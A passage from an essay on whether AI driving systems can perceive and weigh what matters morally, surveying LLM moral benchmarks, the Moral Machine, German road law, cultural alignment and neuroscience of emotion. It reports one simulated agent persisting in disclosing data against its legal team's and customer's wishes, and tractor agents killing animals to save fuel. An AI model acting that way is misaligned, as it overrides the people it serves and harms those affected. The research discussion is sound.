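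Stability is also different from correctness, as Kilov and colleagues acknowledge. A model that produced the same vague list for every case would be perfectly stable. Similarly, if a car always drove at 10 km/h, a billboard would never affect how it treated children, but children wouldn't affect its speed either. The comparison with unrelated cases gives some protection against this, because a model with only one list would have a floor of 1 and couldn't exceed it.

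The cases may have made the task easier. GPT-5.4 wrote them and was also one of the eight models tested. Kilov and colleagues then favoured the cases whose wording scored highest for moral content on a dictionary of moral words. This is a reasonable way to get clear examples, but words like "betrayed" may still have stood out after the researchers added noise. The 2025 experiment had removed such words. So the two results don't contradict each other, and the newer one doesn't show that models have overcome the weakness found in the older one.

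### Naming a feature and acting on it

Models seem able to identify more morally relevant points than they include in free-form answers. *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2026) is a benchmark of moral dilemmas with checklists of points that a good analysis should cover. Chiu et al. found that a model's results in mathematics, coding and science don't predict its results on the benchmark. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that the benchmark underestimates models because it compares their free-form answers with checklists written by philosophers. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write checklists too, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89% of the philosophers' points, compared with about 71% in its free-form answers on the same 100 cases.

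Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the criteria in the philosophers' checklists broke the benchmark's own requirement that criteria be general. After the researchers rewrote the criteria, the models' scores rose by an average of 18.4 points. The models' checklists also included many considerations that the philosophers had left out.

The 89% is less impressive given that Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model by current standards, covered 81% of the philosophers' points with its checklists. Perhaps even small models have extensive moral knowledge, as Zhu and Lazar believe, but a long list of standard considerations might also cover most of what a philosopher would write about any dilemma. Either way, the free-form scores are more relevant to driving, where no one prompts the system for a checklist.

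A model may also notice a feature and give it the wrong weight. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then changed one thing at a time, by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with the decision-maker's family. Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points.

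People's judgments shifted in the same direction as the models', but different changes had the largest effect. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the family version had the largest effect, at 12.2 percentage points, followed by vivid suffering at 10.5 and explicit benefits at 8.3. Most models responded most strongly to explicit benefits. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas didn't necessarily react as they did to the changes, so checking a system's verdicts on standard cases provides little evidence about which features influence those verdicts.

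It isn't obvious that the models should copy people here. A parent who risks strangers' lives to save her own child is easy to understand, but few people would want a car to treat pedestrians worse because its passengers are a family. Vivid language is even harder to defend as a reason, since a screaming child is not necessarily in more danger than a silent one. Sauter and Schirmer also found that they could increase or reduce a model's sensitivity to context by adjusting its internal activity while it ran. Developers may therefore be able to choose how much weight a model gives such details, but they still have to decide what weight is right.

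The most pessimistic of the 2026 studies tested models' decisions instead of lists or opinions. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, put nine models in charge of simulated tasks. In one, the model monitored an industrial site with a developing chemical leak. It was told to wait for legal review, but waiting might let the spill spread. In the others, it advised a confused elderly customer who might buy an upgrade and answered questions about a financial company's use of personal data.

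Libert and colleagues don't say which decision is right in the ambiguous versions. They require only that the decisions hang together, and they score this from four components:

*C* = (*S* · *M* · *D* · max(0, *P*))^(1/4)

*S* measures whether decisions stay the same when only the wording changes. *M* measures whether they move in one direction as the stakes rise. *D* is low when a model chooses almost at random, and for a given level of stakes it equals 1 − 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is how often the model acts. *P* equals 2*c* − 1, where *c* is the share of correct decisions in extra versions of each task in which everyone involved wants the same thing and the authorities permit it. Because the formula multiplies the components, a model that completely fails on one of them scores 0 overall.

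The models' average scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.75. Rewording a task without changing the stakes or any morally relevant facts shifted how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted by up to 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points between wordings on at least one task. Doing well on one task also didn't mean doing well on another, as Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the questions about data.

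Libert and colleagues conclude that such agents don't yet have policies coherent enough for anyone to align them with human values. Three tasks can't support a conclusion that broad. The researchers made both options defensible in the ambiguous versions, so a thoughtful person might have wavered where a model did. The study also has no human comparison, and one would be hard to get, because a person asked to make the same decision a hundred times would remember having made it before.

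The versions with a clear answer are more worrying. On the questions about data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a *P* of 0.43, meaning it chose correctly only about 72% of the time. It sometimes insisted on disclosing information even after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had said she would rather read the policy online. It held on to a good general principle, openness, even though the facts had removed the reason for it, as McDowell would expect of someone who applies a rule mechanically.

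GPT-5.4 was tested in both MORPH-1K and this study. The features it named were stable under noise, yet it had the lowest average score for coherent decisions. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but the contrast fits the gap Zhu and Lazar found between what models can list and what they mention unprompted.

### From a written case to a camera feed

An appendix to *Discerning What Matters* describes how the writer of a case does much of the work that a driver would have to do in picking out what matters. Writers leave out clutter, use verbs such as "steal" or "save" that show what is at stake, and usually end with a question that makes clear there is a decision to make. Readers also assume that every detail is there for a reason. So someone who writes "A toddler follows her ball towards the road" has already detected the toddler, classified her and decided that she is worth mentioning.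 A camera at the same spot also records wet leaves, a shop sign and the reflection of a bus, all as prominently as the child.

Success on text still weakens the sceptical claim that only bodily experience can teach which features matter. It shows that a system with no body can learn from human writing that a child's danger matters and a shop sign doesn't, and can often pick out the danger among irrelevant words. But even a system that reasons perfectly about descriptions will fail to protect the child if its cameras miss her or its description of the scene leaves her out.

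The limited evidence from video is less encouraging. Zhu and Lazar cite EgoNormia, a 2025 test of how well models understand physical and social norms in first-person videos. The best vision-language models did far worse than people on it. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the size of that gap is out of date, but the result shows that ability on written cases doesn't automatically carry over to video. Kilov and colleagues limit their conclusion about their own models to reasoning about cases in text.

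The models in MORPH-1K also had more time than a car would. They ran at a high reasoning setting, which can take many seconds. A car at 30 km/h covers about 83 metres in ten seconds, so it can't wait that long before braking. Developers could instead have a slow model mark what mattered in each recording in advance, then train a faster network on the results. NVIDIA already uses explanations written by other models in this way. But the faster network would still learn from a limited set of examples, and if none of them included a crawling baby, it could learn to avoid only small upright figures.

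## Can a system learn a culture's moral priorities, and whose should it learn?

A system that detects every morally relevant feature of a scene still needs priorities. Most people think a child's safety and a dog's safety both matter, but how much weight they give each depends partly on the society they grew up in. A developer who wants a self-driving car to follow local priorities has to find out what they are, and someone has to decide whether the car should follow them at all.

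### Forty million decisions

The largest attempt to measure such priorities is the Moral Machine, the online game about whom a car with failed brakes should spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Of the 13 dilemmas in a session, one was random, and each of the other 12 contrasted people with pets, the young with the elderly, men with women, the fit with the less fit, high status with low, or larger groups with smaller ones. The game also varied whether the car had to swerve, whether one group was inside it and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

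The researchers measured each preference as a difference between two probabilities, averaged over everything else that varied. For age it is

Δ = P(spared | young) − P(spared | elderly)

and it came to 0.49. Since one of the two groups always survives, players must have spared the young about three times in four. For humans against pets the difference was about 0.6, or roughly four times in five. These two preferences and the preference for saving more lives were the strongest of the nine that the game tested.

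Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 players by how similar their answers were, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. Players in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for the young. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence, and its players put humans ahead of pets less consistently than players elsewhere. Players in poorer countries with weaker institutions were also more lenient towards people who crossed illegally, presumably because they see it more often.

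The players chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries. Awad and colleagues think the players resemble the internet users most interested in driverless cars, and warn governments not to treat the results as final. But 492,921 players also answered questions about themselves, and none of the preferences reversed when these players were divided by age, gender, education, income, politics or religion. A more representative sample would therefore probably change the strength of the main preferences more than their direction.

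The forced choice is a bigger problem. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found in 2020 that when people could also answer that the car should treat both sides equally, they mostly preferred that the car ignore age, gender and status. Players of the game also knew exactly who was in the road and who would die, which is information a real car doesn't have. Most of a real car's decisions are about how fast to drive, not whom to hit.

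Even a perfect sample wouldn't supply the numbers a planner needs, because the scores measure how many people agree, not how strongly they feel. If everyone valued a human only slightly more than a dog, every player would spare the human and the score would be 1. If 80% of players valued the human a thousand times more and the rest slightly preferred the dog, the score would be 0.6. The braking formula given earlier requires the ratio of the harm of hitting a dog to that of hitting a child, and nobody can recover that ratio from these data.

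### Where German law departs from the majority

In 2017, before the results came out, an ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry published rules for automated driving. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property when a crash is unavoidable, which matches most players' preferences. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, which conflicts with one of the players' strongest preferences, sparing the young. Rule 9 also leaves open whether a manufacturer may program cars to reduce the number of people hurt. Awad and colleagues warn governments that give children no special status to expect a backlash when a car sacrifices children.

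Parliament put the main points into law in 2021. In its bill to the Bundestag, the government explained that Germany needed its own rules because European approval rules had always been written for vehicles with a human driver. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, as enacted that year, requires an autonomous vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the vehicle can't avoid damaging one protected interest or another, the system must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one person's life or another's, it may not give either life more weight because of personal characteristics.

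German drivers must still take special care around children, so the law treats age as relevant to precaution but not to allocation. A planner with a single list of penalties could easily get this wrong. Suppose it assigns a loss of 150 to hitting a child and 100 to hitting an adult, as in the first example of precaution. The higher penalty makes the car slow down earlier near children, as it should, but it also makes the car steer towards the adult when a collision is unavoidable. Lawyers could argue about whether a forecast that a child would suffer worse injuries amounts to weighting by age. A developer could avoid that argument by giving both the same penalty and making the car more cautious in another way, either by accounting for the higher chance that a child steps out or by setting a lower speed near children.

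There is a serious case for the popular view that we should favour the young. An older person has usually had more of life already, and a rule that favours the young treats everyone alike over a whole lifetime, since everyone is young first. But age is only a rough guide to how many years someone has left, and some people who are old now never benefited from such a rule. German constitutional law also discourages weighing lives against each other at all. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked plane with innocent people on board. A survey finding that most people would sacrifice the older pedestrian doesn't establish that she has no right to equal protection.

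### What language models choose

Since developers now build language models into driving systems, several teams have tested these models on the Moral Machine's dilemmas. The earliest test, *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023), found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 broadly shared people's preference for humans over pets and for saving more lives, but tended to be more uncompromising. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the test to 52 models. The table uses the same measure as before, where 0 means no preference.

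| Preference | People | Most GPT-4o models |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Young over elderly | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | above 0.5 |

New versions of a model sometimes reversed its preferences. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash scored −0.7 on the last row (they nearly always saved the passengers), while a later version scored 0.7. People have almost no preference here. An operator who installed that update would have changed whom the car protects, possibly without knowing it.

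Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, used Google Translate to put the dilemmas into 107 languages and tested 19 models. For each of six contrasts, they recorded how often a model spared one side (*m*ᵢ) and how often people did (*h*ᵢ), and combined the differences into a distance:

distance = √[Σ(*m*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ)²]

This score is 0 for a perfect match and about 2.45 at most. Only three models scored below 0.6. The best of them, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. Models did not generally do worse in languages with fewer speakers. In one group of languages, which includes Georgian and Filipino, Llama 3.1 70B gave animals' lives more weight, while in all the others it always chose the humans. This difference may reflect the text it learned from or the quality of the translations, so it doesn't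 show that Georgians care more about animals. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) similarly cautions against treating differences between languages as evidence of fixed moral outlooks among their speakers.

Larger models come closer to people, but slowly. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, compared 75 model configurations and found that the distance *D* from the worldwide human average falls with model size *S* roughly as

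*D* ∝ *S*^(−0.10)

Making a model ten times larger removes about 21% of the distance, so halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times larger. Models that reason at length before answering also came closer, especially smaller ones.

Probably nobody should want the distance between a model's choices and people's to reach zero. People spare the human over the pet about four times in five, so a model that matched them perfectly would choose to run over the human about one time in five. Jin and colleagues criticise GPT-4o mini for always choosing the human, because this misses the variety in people's answers. Suppose people split 80 to 20 on all six contrasts. A model that always sided with the majority would be √6 × 0.2 ≈ 0.49 away from them, which is about as far as the best model in the study was in many languages. The distance is useful for studying how well a model predicts a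 population's answers, but it is a poor measure of how a car should behave because it penalises a model for choosing consistently.

This also affects attempts to teach models a particular country's priorities. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses the World Values Survey to write four personas for each of 20 countries: a young person, a middle-aged person, an older person, and one for the country as a whole. The method combines the model's answers under the four personas and gradually pulls each decision towards the average of its earlier decisions for that country. On six of seven models, this reduced the distance between the model's answers and the country's own Moral Machine answers by 10 to 24%. Simply describing the country's values in the prompt hardly helped.

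But most of the improvement had little to do with the country. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, the method reduced the average distance from about 0.45 to 0.36. When Dao-Sy and colleagues gave it the personas of a random country, or of the most different one, the result was worse by at most 0.003. With a model twice the size, the wrong personas made the result worse by about 0.02. They acknowledge that less extreme decisions score better on the measure, so the method probably worked largely by making the models' decisions less extreme. They also write that "alignment is not legitimacy", meaning that a match with majority opinion doesn't show that the majority ought to get its way.

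### Animals against fuel

The Moral Machine has participants choose between saving a person and saving a pet. Drivers more often have to decide whether to accept a small inconvenience, such as a few seconds' delay, to save an animal. A system can rank humans above animals without valuing animals at all.

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested this by putting nine language models in charge of tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it or go round it, which usually took 2 extra units of fuel from a tank of about 200. One set of instructions said that the crew's score would depend partly on its morality, but didn't define morality. With these instructions, GPT-5.6 Terra ran over 0.4% of the animals, while GPT-4o mini, the model that always chose humans over animals in the multilingual test, ran over 98.8%. GPT-4o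 mini's two results are consistent, because the tractor test measures how a model weighs harm to an animal against the fuel needed to avoid it, and a choice between a human and a dog doesn't measure that.

All nine models avoided the rocks, which would have damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls. All nine also killed wild animals, such as opossums and boars, more often than they killed farm animals. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models were protecting the farmer's property more than the animals, though people also write more affectionately about ducks than about opossums.

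The models' concern for animals depended heavily on the instructions. When the instructions didn't mention morality, all six models that reason before answering killed more than 84% of the animals. When the instructions mentioned morality but also included four lines about how the tractor works, the share of animals killed rose from 3% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 4% to 39% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding neutral text of the same length made no difference. These models had learned that a moral person avoids the pig, but whether they acted on it depended on what else the instructions contained. A person who had grown up caring about animals would probably not need to be reminded of morality, although many human drivers do run over opossums.

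### Delphi and the average opinion

Another way to learn priorities is to collect verdicts on everyday behaviour and train a system to predict new ones. Delphi, released in 2021, is the best-known attempt. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), it learned from 1.7 million crowdworker judgments taken from existing datasets. When a user types in an action, Delphi labels it with a verdict. It labels killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save your child as okay, and exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child as wrong. So it picked up something about how one consideration can outweigh another. Other verdicts make less sense. Nautilus reports that it labelled becoming a robot "bad" and becoming a cyborg "acceptable".

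Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that the project would still be flawed if Delphi gave better verdicts. Many of the situations it was trained on came from the internet forum Reddit, and in the datasets that describe the people who judged them, most were white Americans. At best, Delphi could reproduce what this group thought at the time. Its makers had described it as a model of what people think, not of what is right. Talat and colleagues reply that a system that gives users the verdict "it's wrong" is making a moral judgment, whatever its makers call it.

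Their main objection is to averaging moral opinions. The average of a crowd's guesses at an ox's weight can be very accurate because the ox has a weight and individual errors cancel out, but moral opinions needn't work this way. In parts of Europe, most people hold prejudices against Roma, and averaging their opinions would preserve the prejudice. Talat and colleagues point out that societies came to reject slavery because some people argued against the accepted view. On their account, ethics is this continuing debate, and a model that turns the opinions of one moment into verdicts leaves nobody to argue with or hold responsible.

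Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), who built Delphi, describe it in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* as predicting the judgments of people in the United States, and concede that it has limited cultural awareness and absorbs biases. They base the approach on the philosopher John Rawls's idea that one can work towards moral principles from people's considered judgments about particular cases. They propose combining such judgments with principles that come from elsewhere and can correct them. They also point out that millions of people already use AI systems to help them make decisions. If these systems influence moral choices anyway, leaving morality out of their training isn't neutral.

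The reply deals reasonably well with the charge that Delphi confuses opinion with truth, because principles from outside could overrule a popular prejudice, but less well with the charge about debate, since somebody still has to choose the principles and answer for them. Talat and colleagues recommend treating machines more like seat belts, which protect people without any grasp of ethics. The comparison only partly fits driving, because a planner has to choose between braking for a dog and protecting the car behind, and its penalties amount to a moral ranking even if no one calls them that. German law shows one way to make such a ranking accountable. Parliament voted on it in public, courts can interpret it, and a later parliament can change it.

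### Learning altruism in a kitchen

Inverse reinforcement learning infers people's goals from their behaviour rather than their verdicts. It looks for a reward function, a rule that scores situations, that would explain the observed behaviour. The system then chooses its own actions to maximise that reward. Behaviour alone can't determine what people want, so researchers usually assume that people are more or less competent at getting it.

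Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tried this with a cooking game. They recruited 190 Americans who identified as white and 110 who identified as Latino. Each controlled a chef who had to make as many onion soups as possible in a minute. A second chef, on the other side of the kitchen, had to walk much further for onions and kept asking for help. Players could leave an onion on a bridge between the two sides, but that took time away from making their own soup. They didn't know the computer controlled the other chef.

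In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup and white players 0.14. Oliveira and colleagues then trained one system on each group's play. They compared how rewarding each system found sharing and cooking:

sharing ratio = average reward while sharing ÷ average reward while cooking

The system trained on Latino players had the higher ratio, both in the original kitchen layout and in six new ones, without further training. It also donated more often in a quite different task, where it received an income and could give some of it to a poorer partner.

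This is an advantage over copying, because a system that had only copied movements in the kitchen would have had nothing to copy in a task about money. But the researchers gave their system a good deal of help. They chose the features that the reward could depend on, and they specified by hand that an onion in one task corresponds to money in the other. They also didn't ask human players to do the donation task, so nobody knows whether Latino players would give more. The result shows that a learned priority can carry over to a new task, but not yet that the system applies it there as the people it learned from would.

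Players within each group also differed from one another much more than the group averages did. The averages differed by 0.10, while the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 0.28 among Latino players and 0.21 among white players. A system that treated everyone as typical of their group would misjudge many of them. For the same reason, Dao-Sy and colleagues say a system should never infer a person's values from their nationality.

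In the second round, players swapped sides and needed help themselves. Half of them met a computer-controlled chef that shared its onions. In the third round, back on the easier side, the players it had helped shared significantly more than in the first round, while those who had received no help hardly changed. So a machine can influence the behaviour that it or later systems will learn from.

### Local habits on the road

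Traffic law leaves out much of what a driver has to learn about a new place. In Britain, flashing the headlights often means "after you", although the Highway Code says to use it only to show that you are there. In many other countries it means "I'm not stopping". In one of those countries, a car that has learned the British meaning could pull out in front of a lorry. Merging habits also differ, which is why the driver from Bucharest eased off when she reached Thessaloniki.

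The standing of animals varies too. Many Hindus regard cows as sacred, and in much of India drivers routinely steer around cattle resting in the road. Recordings of their driving would teach a car to do the same, but wouldn't show how much of the drivers' care comes from reverence and how much from not wanting to hit a heavy animal. The difference would matter with a small calf, which is less dangerous to hit. In Britain, the Road Traffic Act 1988 requires a driver who hits a dog, horse, cow, sheep, pig or goat to stop, but not one who hits a cat. The list favours working animals and livestock, somewhat as the models on the tractors did. Many cat owners would not accept it as a moral ranking, so a system that learned from the statute would learn different priorities from one that learned from those owners.

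Even a system's ability to detect animals can depend on where it was developed. In 2017, Volvo's engineers in Australia found that a system developed to detect large animals such as elk had trouble with kangaroos. It estimated distance by where an animal stood on the ground, so a kangaroo in mid-hop seemed further away than it was.

Driving systems can adapt to a new country fairly quickly in most respects. The British developer Wayve reported in 2025 that about 500 hours of extra driving data from the United States brought its system up to the standard it had reached at home. When Waymo started work in Tokyo that year, local taxi drivers first drove its cars manually to collect data. These examples suggest that a system can readily learn to drive on the other side of the road, read different signs and merge as the locals do, because these situations come up constantly. They are weaker evidence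 that a system can learn local priorities, because in 500 hours it might record thousands of merges but very few moments when a driver had to choose between an animal and a passenger's comfort.

Regulators can also require adaptation place by place. Germany's 2021 law allows autonomous vehicles only in defined operating areas, as a committee report to the Bundestag explains. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, complains that adding a few neighbouring streets can amount to applying for approval again. Bitkom wants a simpler procedure when the safety concept stays the same, and eventually a single European permit. Easier expansion seems reasonable for neighbouring streets but less so across national borders, because a flash of the headlights may mean opposite things in different countries.

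### Predicting a norm and helping to correct it

A system can learn what a culture expects without sharing its priorities. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) reports that language models predict that people will give more weight to loyalty when someone close to them is involved, yet the models' own decisions stay closer to their judgments of what is morally right. Similarly, a self-driving car could predict that local drivers will run amber lights, yet not run them itself.

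Members of a culture not only predict its norms but also complain when someone breaks them, and sometimes persuade others that a norm is wrong. Drink-driving was widely tolerated within living memory, and attitudes changed partly because bereaved parents and others campaigned against it. A system trained on opinions from 1970 could have predicted people's verdicts on drink-driving very accurately, but its predictions would have supported the habit that the campaigners were trying to end.

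The correction can come from people instead of the car. People could challenge Waymo over the school buses because they could see what its cars had done and knew whom to hold responsible. Challenging a priority is harder when it is hidden inside a network that learned it from millions of anonymous choices. If a car always passes a little closer to cyclists than to pedestrians, the cyclists may never find out, and the company may not know either unless it tests for the difference.

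Large fleets of driverless cars also change the norms around them, as the generous chef did in the kitchen. If pedestrians learn that these cars always stop, more of them will step out without looking, and the next system will learn from recordings in which this is normal. A human driver who dislikes the change can complain to a neighbour or a councillor. A language model could draft the same complaint, perhaps persuasively, but at present its developers decide which objections it is likely to raise, and a court would hold them, rather than the model, liable if it got the priorities wrong.

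## Does a machine need feelings or an upbringing to respond to what matters?

A person can know that something matters without being moved by it. A driver who is late for work may agree that children near a school deserve extra care and still drive past at full speed. A language model can also explain at length why a child's death is terrible, but the explanation won't slow a car unless something connects it to the brakes.

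The braking formula can show the difference. As before, *p* is the probability that the figure ahead is a child, *q* the chance of hitting it without braking hard, *H* the harm and *B* the cost of braking. Let *w* be how much the harm counts in the decision, from 0 for complete indifference to 1 for full concern. Leaving dogs aside, the driver brakes hard when

*w* · *p* · *q* · *H* > *B*

With the invented values from earlier (*q* = 0.5, *H* = 1000 and *B* = 5), a driver who is certain that the figure is a child brakes as long as *w* is above 0.01. Even someone who cares a fiftieth as much as they should will brake. But if there is only a 2% chance that the figure is a child, *w* has to be above 0.5. Indifference is therefore most dangerous when harm is unlikely and caution has a drawback, as on most drives past parked cars.

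Safe behaviour therefore requires both accurate knowledge and a high enough *w*. In people, *w* seems to depend heavily on feelings such as dread and pity. In a planner, the penalties in its software determine *w*. Sceptics doubt that penalties can substitute for feelings.

### The case for feeling

A sceptical essay in VoegelinView argues that people need emotion to deal with one another, and that without it they become callous calculators who look only at outcomes. It also argues, as McDowell does, that no set of rules can capture morality.

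The essay treats reading other people's emotions and having emotions as if they went together, but software might recognise a frightened face without being afraid. It also relies on studies of how infants respond to helpers, whose results the ManyBabies 4 laboratories couldn't replicate. Its claim about what people are like without emotion is easier to test, because some people with brain damage or psychopathy come close to lacking it.

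Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, makes a different argument, drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita. Sparrow imagines a man named Adam, whose father is in a coma. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will probably die, and his father's organs could save three people. Adam enters the details into an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it recommends and sleeps well. Sparrow thinks Adam has been foolish. Adam could reasonably use an app to work out the interest on a mortgage, because anyone could do that sum for him. But a moral decision belongs to the person who faces it, and if Adam later feels remorse, it will be for what he did, not for the app's calculations.

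Sparrow concludes that no machine can act ethically, because its decisions are never decisions *for it*. Its life can't be ruined by guilt or transformed by forgiveness. It also lacks the history and the expressive face that give weight to a wise person's advice.

The story is convincing about Adam, who is trying to avoid a decision that only he can make. It is less convincing about a car, because a parent whose child it stopped for wouldn't complain that it hadn't agonised first. Sparrow accepts that a machine's choices can have better or worse consequences. He infers that only the designers and users are doing ethics, and that when they can't foresee the situations a machine will face, high stakes may be a strong reason not to use it. That worry is reasonable for a car that encounters a crawling baby for the first time, but it is about reliability, and we can't judge the car's reliability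 from its lack of remorse.

Remorse has a practical function, because a driver who feels it after hitting a child will probably drive more carefully. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests that a machine could have a functional form of guilt that helps it correct its errors. Waymo's software recalls already correct some errors, although people have to notice them first.

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make a related argument about autonomous weapons. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) explains that they wanted an objection that better technology couldn't remove and that wouldn't apply equally to driverless cars. They argue that even a weapon whose moral decisions were as good as a human's would be objectionable, because it couldn't kill for the right reasons. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier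 who follows the laws of war but doesn't care about the people those laws protect. Most of us would be uneasy about sending him into battle. They grant that other considerations, such as far fewer mistakes, could outweigh this objection.

*Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* disputes the argument. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that soldiers don't always act for the right reasons either, and that a weapon that can't act for a wrong reason may be preferable to a soldier who might. The reply is even stronger when applied to driving, because human drivers tailgate out of anger and speed to impress their friends. The reply's weakness is that a system can reproduce the effects of a bad motive it doesn't have, such as the prejudice of the people who labelled its training clips.

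The soldier makes us uneasy partly because we suspect he will behave differently when nobody is watching. A person's motives are useful evidence about conduct we can't observe. The equivalent for a car is evidence about how it behaves outside the tests, and developers can collect some of that without deciding whether the car has motives.

### What brain damage takes away

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, helps bring emotion into decisions. Adults with damage there often still know right from wrong. The best-known case is a patient known as EVR, who had surgery for a brain tumour at 35. He still did well on tests of social knowledge and moral reasoning, but he made a series of ruinous decisions about money, work and marriage.

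Michael Koenigs and colleagues tested the moral judgments of such patients in 2007. They gave 50 short scenarios to six people with damage to this region on both sides of the brain, 12 people with damage elsewhere and 12 healthy people. The six answered much like the others when a scenario had no moral content or involved only indirect harm, and also on eight scenarios in which someone would personally harm another for a plainly bad reason. But they approved of the harm more often in 13 harder scenarios, in which harming one person would save several, for example by pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley.

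A review of later work, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, reports the same pattern. The patients decide faster in these extreme cases and show less of the skin sweating that signals emotional arousal. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* adds that healthy people with a stronger sweat response are less willing to approve of harm for the greater good. It concludes that emotions seem to cause at least some moral judgments.

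VoegelinView is partly right that people with blunted emotions give more weight to outcomes, but they do so only in a narrow set of cases and don't lose their moral judgment in general. In the review, these patients also tend to ignore intentions, judging accidental and attempted harm mainly by what happened. That result is more worrying for ordinary precaution on the road, because a driver with this deficit might be poor at telling a threat from a bystander.

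The patients' behavior in the ultimatum game makes it hard to explain all this by a simple lack of feeling. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. *The role of social cognition in decision making* notes that the patients rejected unfair offers more often than other people, as if they were angrier. The game also involved real money, whereas nobody knows what the patients would do on a real footbridge.

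*Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) examines patients with damage to the hippocampus, which people need to remember events and imagine scenes. These patients were less likely than healthy people to approve of harming one person to save several, and their skin responses were stronger. Sound moral judgment therefore seems to need a working imagination as well as working emotions. A driving system's prediction program is a rough substitute for imagination.

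Prefrontal damage in infancy is much worse than damage in adulthood. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults who had injured their prefrontal cortex as infants. A vehicle had run over one when she was 15 months old, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other when he was three months old. Both had normal intelligence and grew up in stable homes with educated parents, and their siblings turned out well. But both lied, stole and neglected their own children, and neither showed remorse. Unlike patients injured as adults, they also reasoned about moral problems at the level of young children, mainly in terms of avoiding punishment.

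Anderson's evidence comes from only two patients. *The neurobiology of moral sense*, a review, says that brain damage before age 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour that resists correction. Both of Anderson's patients were injured as babies, so their cases can't show that the risk lasts that long.

Still, the contrast between early and late damage is some of the best evidence for the sceptic. The two patients with early damage had what we would normally call a good upbringing, and it didn't work. Apparently, a child has to feel something about praise, blame and other people's distress in order to learn from them. A learned system has an objective in place of such feelings. The early patients resemble a network with good training data but a faulty objective, which kept it from learning from the data. Adults like EVR resemble a network that finished its training and then lost the link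 between what it had learned and what it did.

If this comparison is right, the machine needs something that, like feeling, both teaches it what matters and makes that knowledge influence how it acts. The evidence from patients can't show that only a feeling could do this, because nobody has studied a person who had a different signal in place of feelings.

### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

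Psychopathy may offer a purer case of knowing without caring. Much of the research on it uses the distinction between moral rules and conventional ones, which depend on authority. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that children as young as three accept talking in class if the teacher allows it, but say that hitting is wrong even with the teacher's permission.

Among drivers, the distinction is between those who speed up as soon as a school zone's lower speed limit ends and those who stay slow until they have passed the children.

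In 1995 James Blair gave the test to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders. The psychopaths didn't distinguish between the two kinds of rule. Surprisingly, they treated conventional rules as moral ones, saying that even trivial acts would be wrong whatever the authorities allowed. Blair argued that people who don't feel others' distress never learn what makes hitting different from talking in class. But the psychopaths may also have condemned everything because they hoped it would help them get released.

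Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl removed that incentive in 2012. They told 109 prisoners in advance how many of the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules and asked them to say which, so calling everything wrong no longer made a prisoner look good. Overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the prisoners did, but two components of psychopathy predicted somewhat worse performance, as did lower intelligence. This study was larger and better designed than Blair's, so it deserves more weight.

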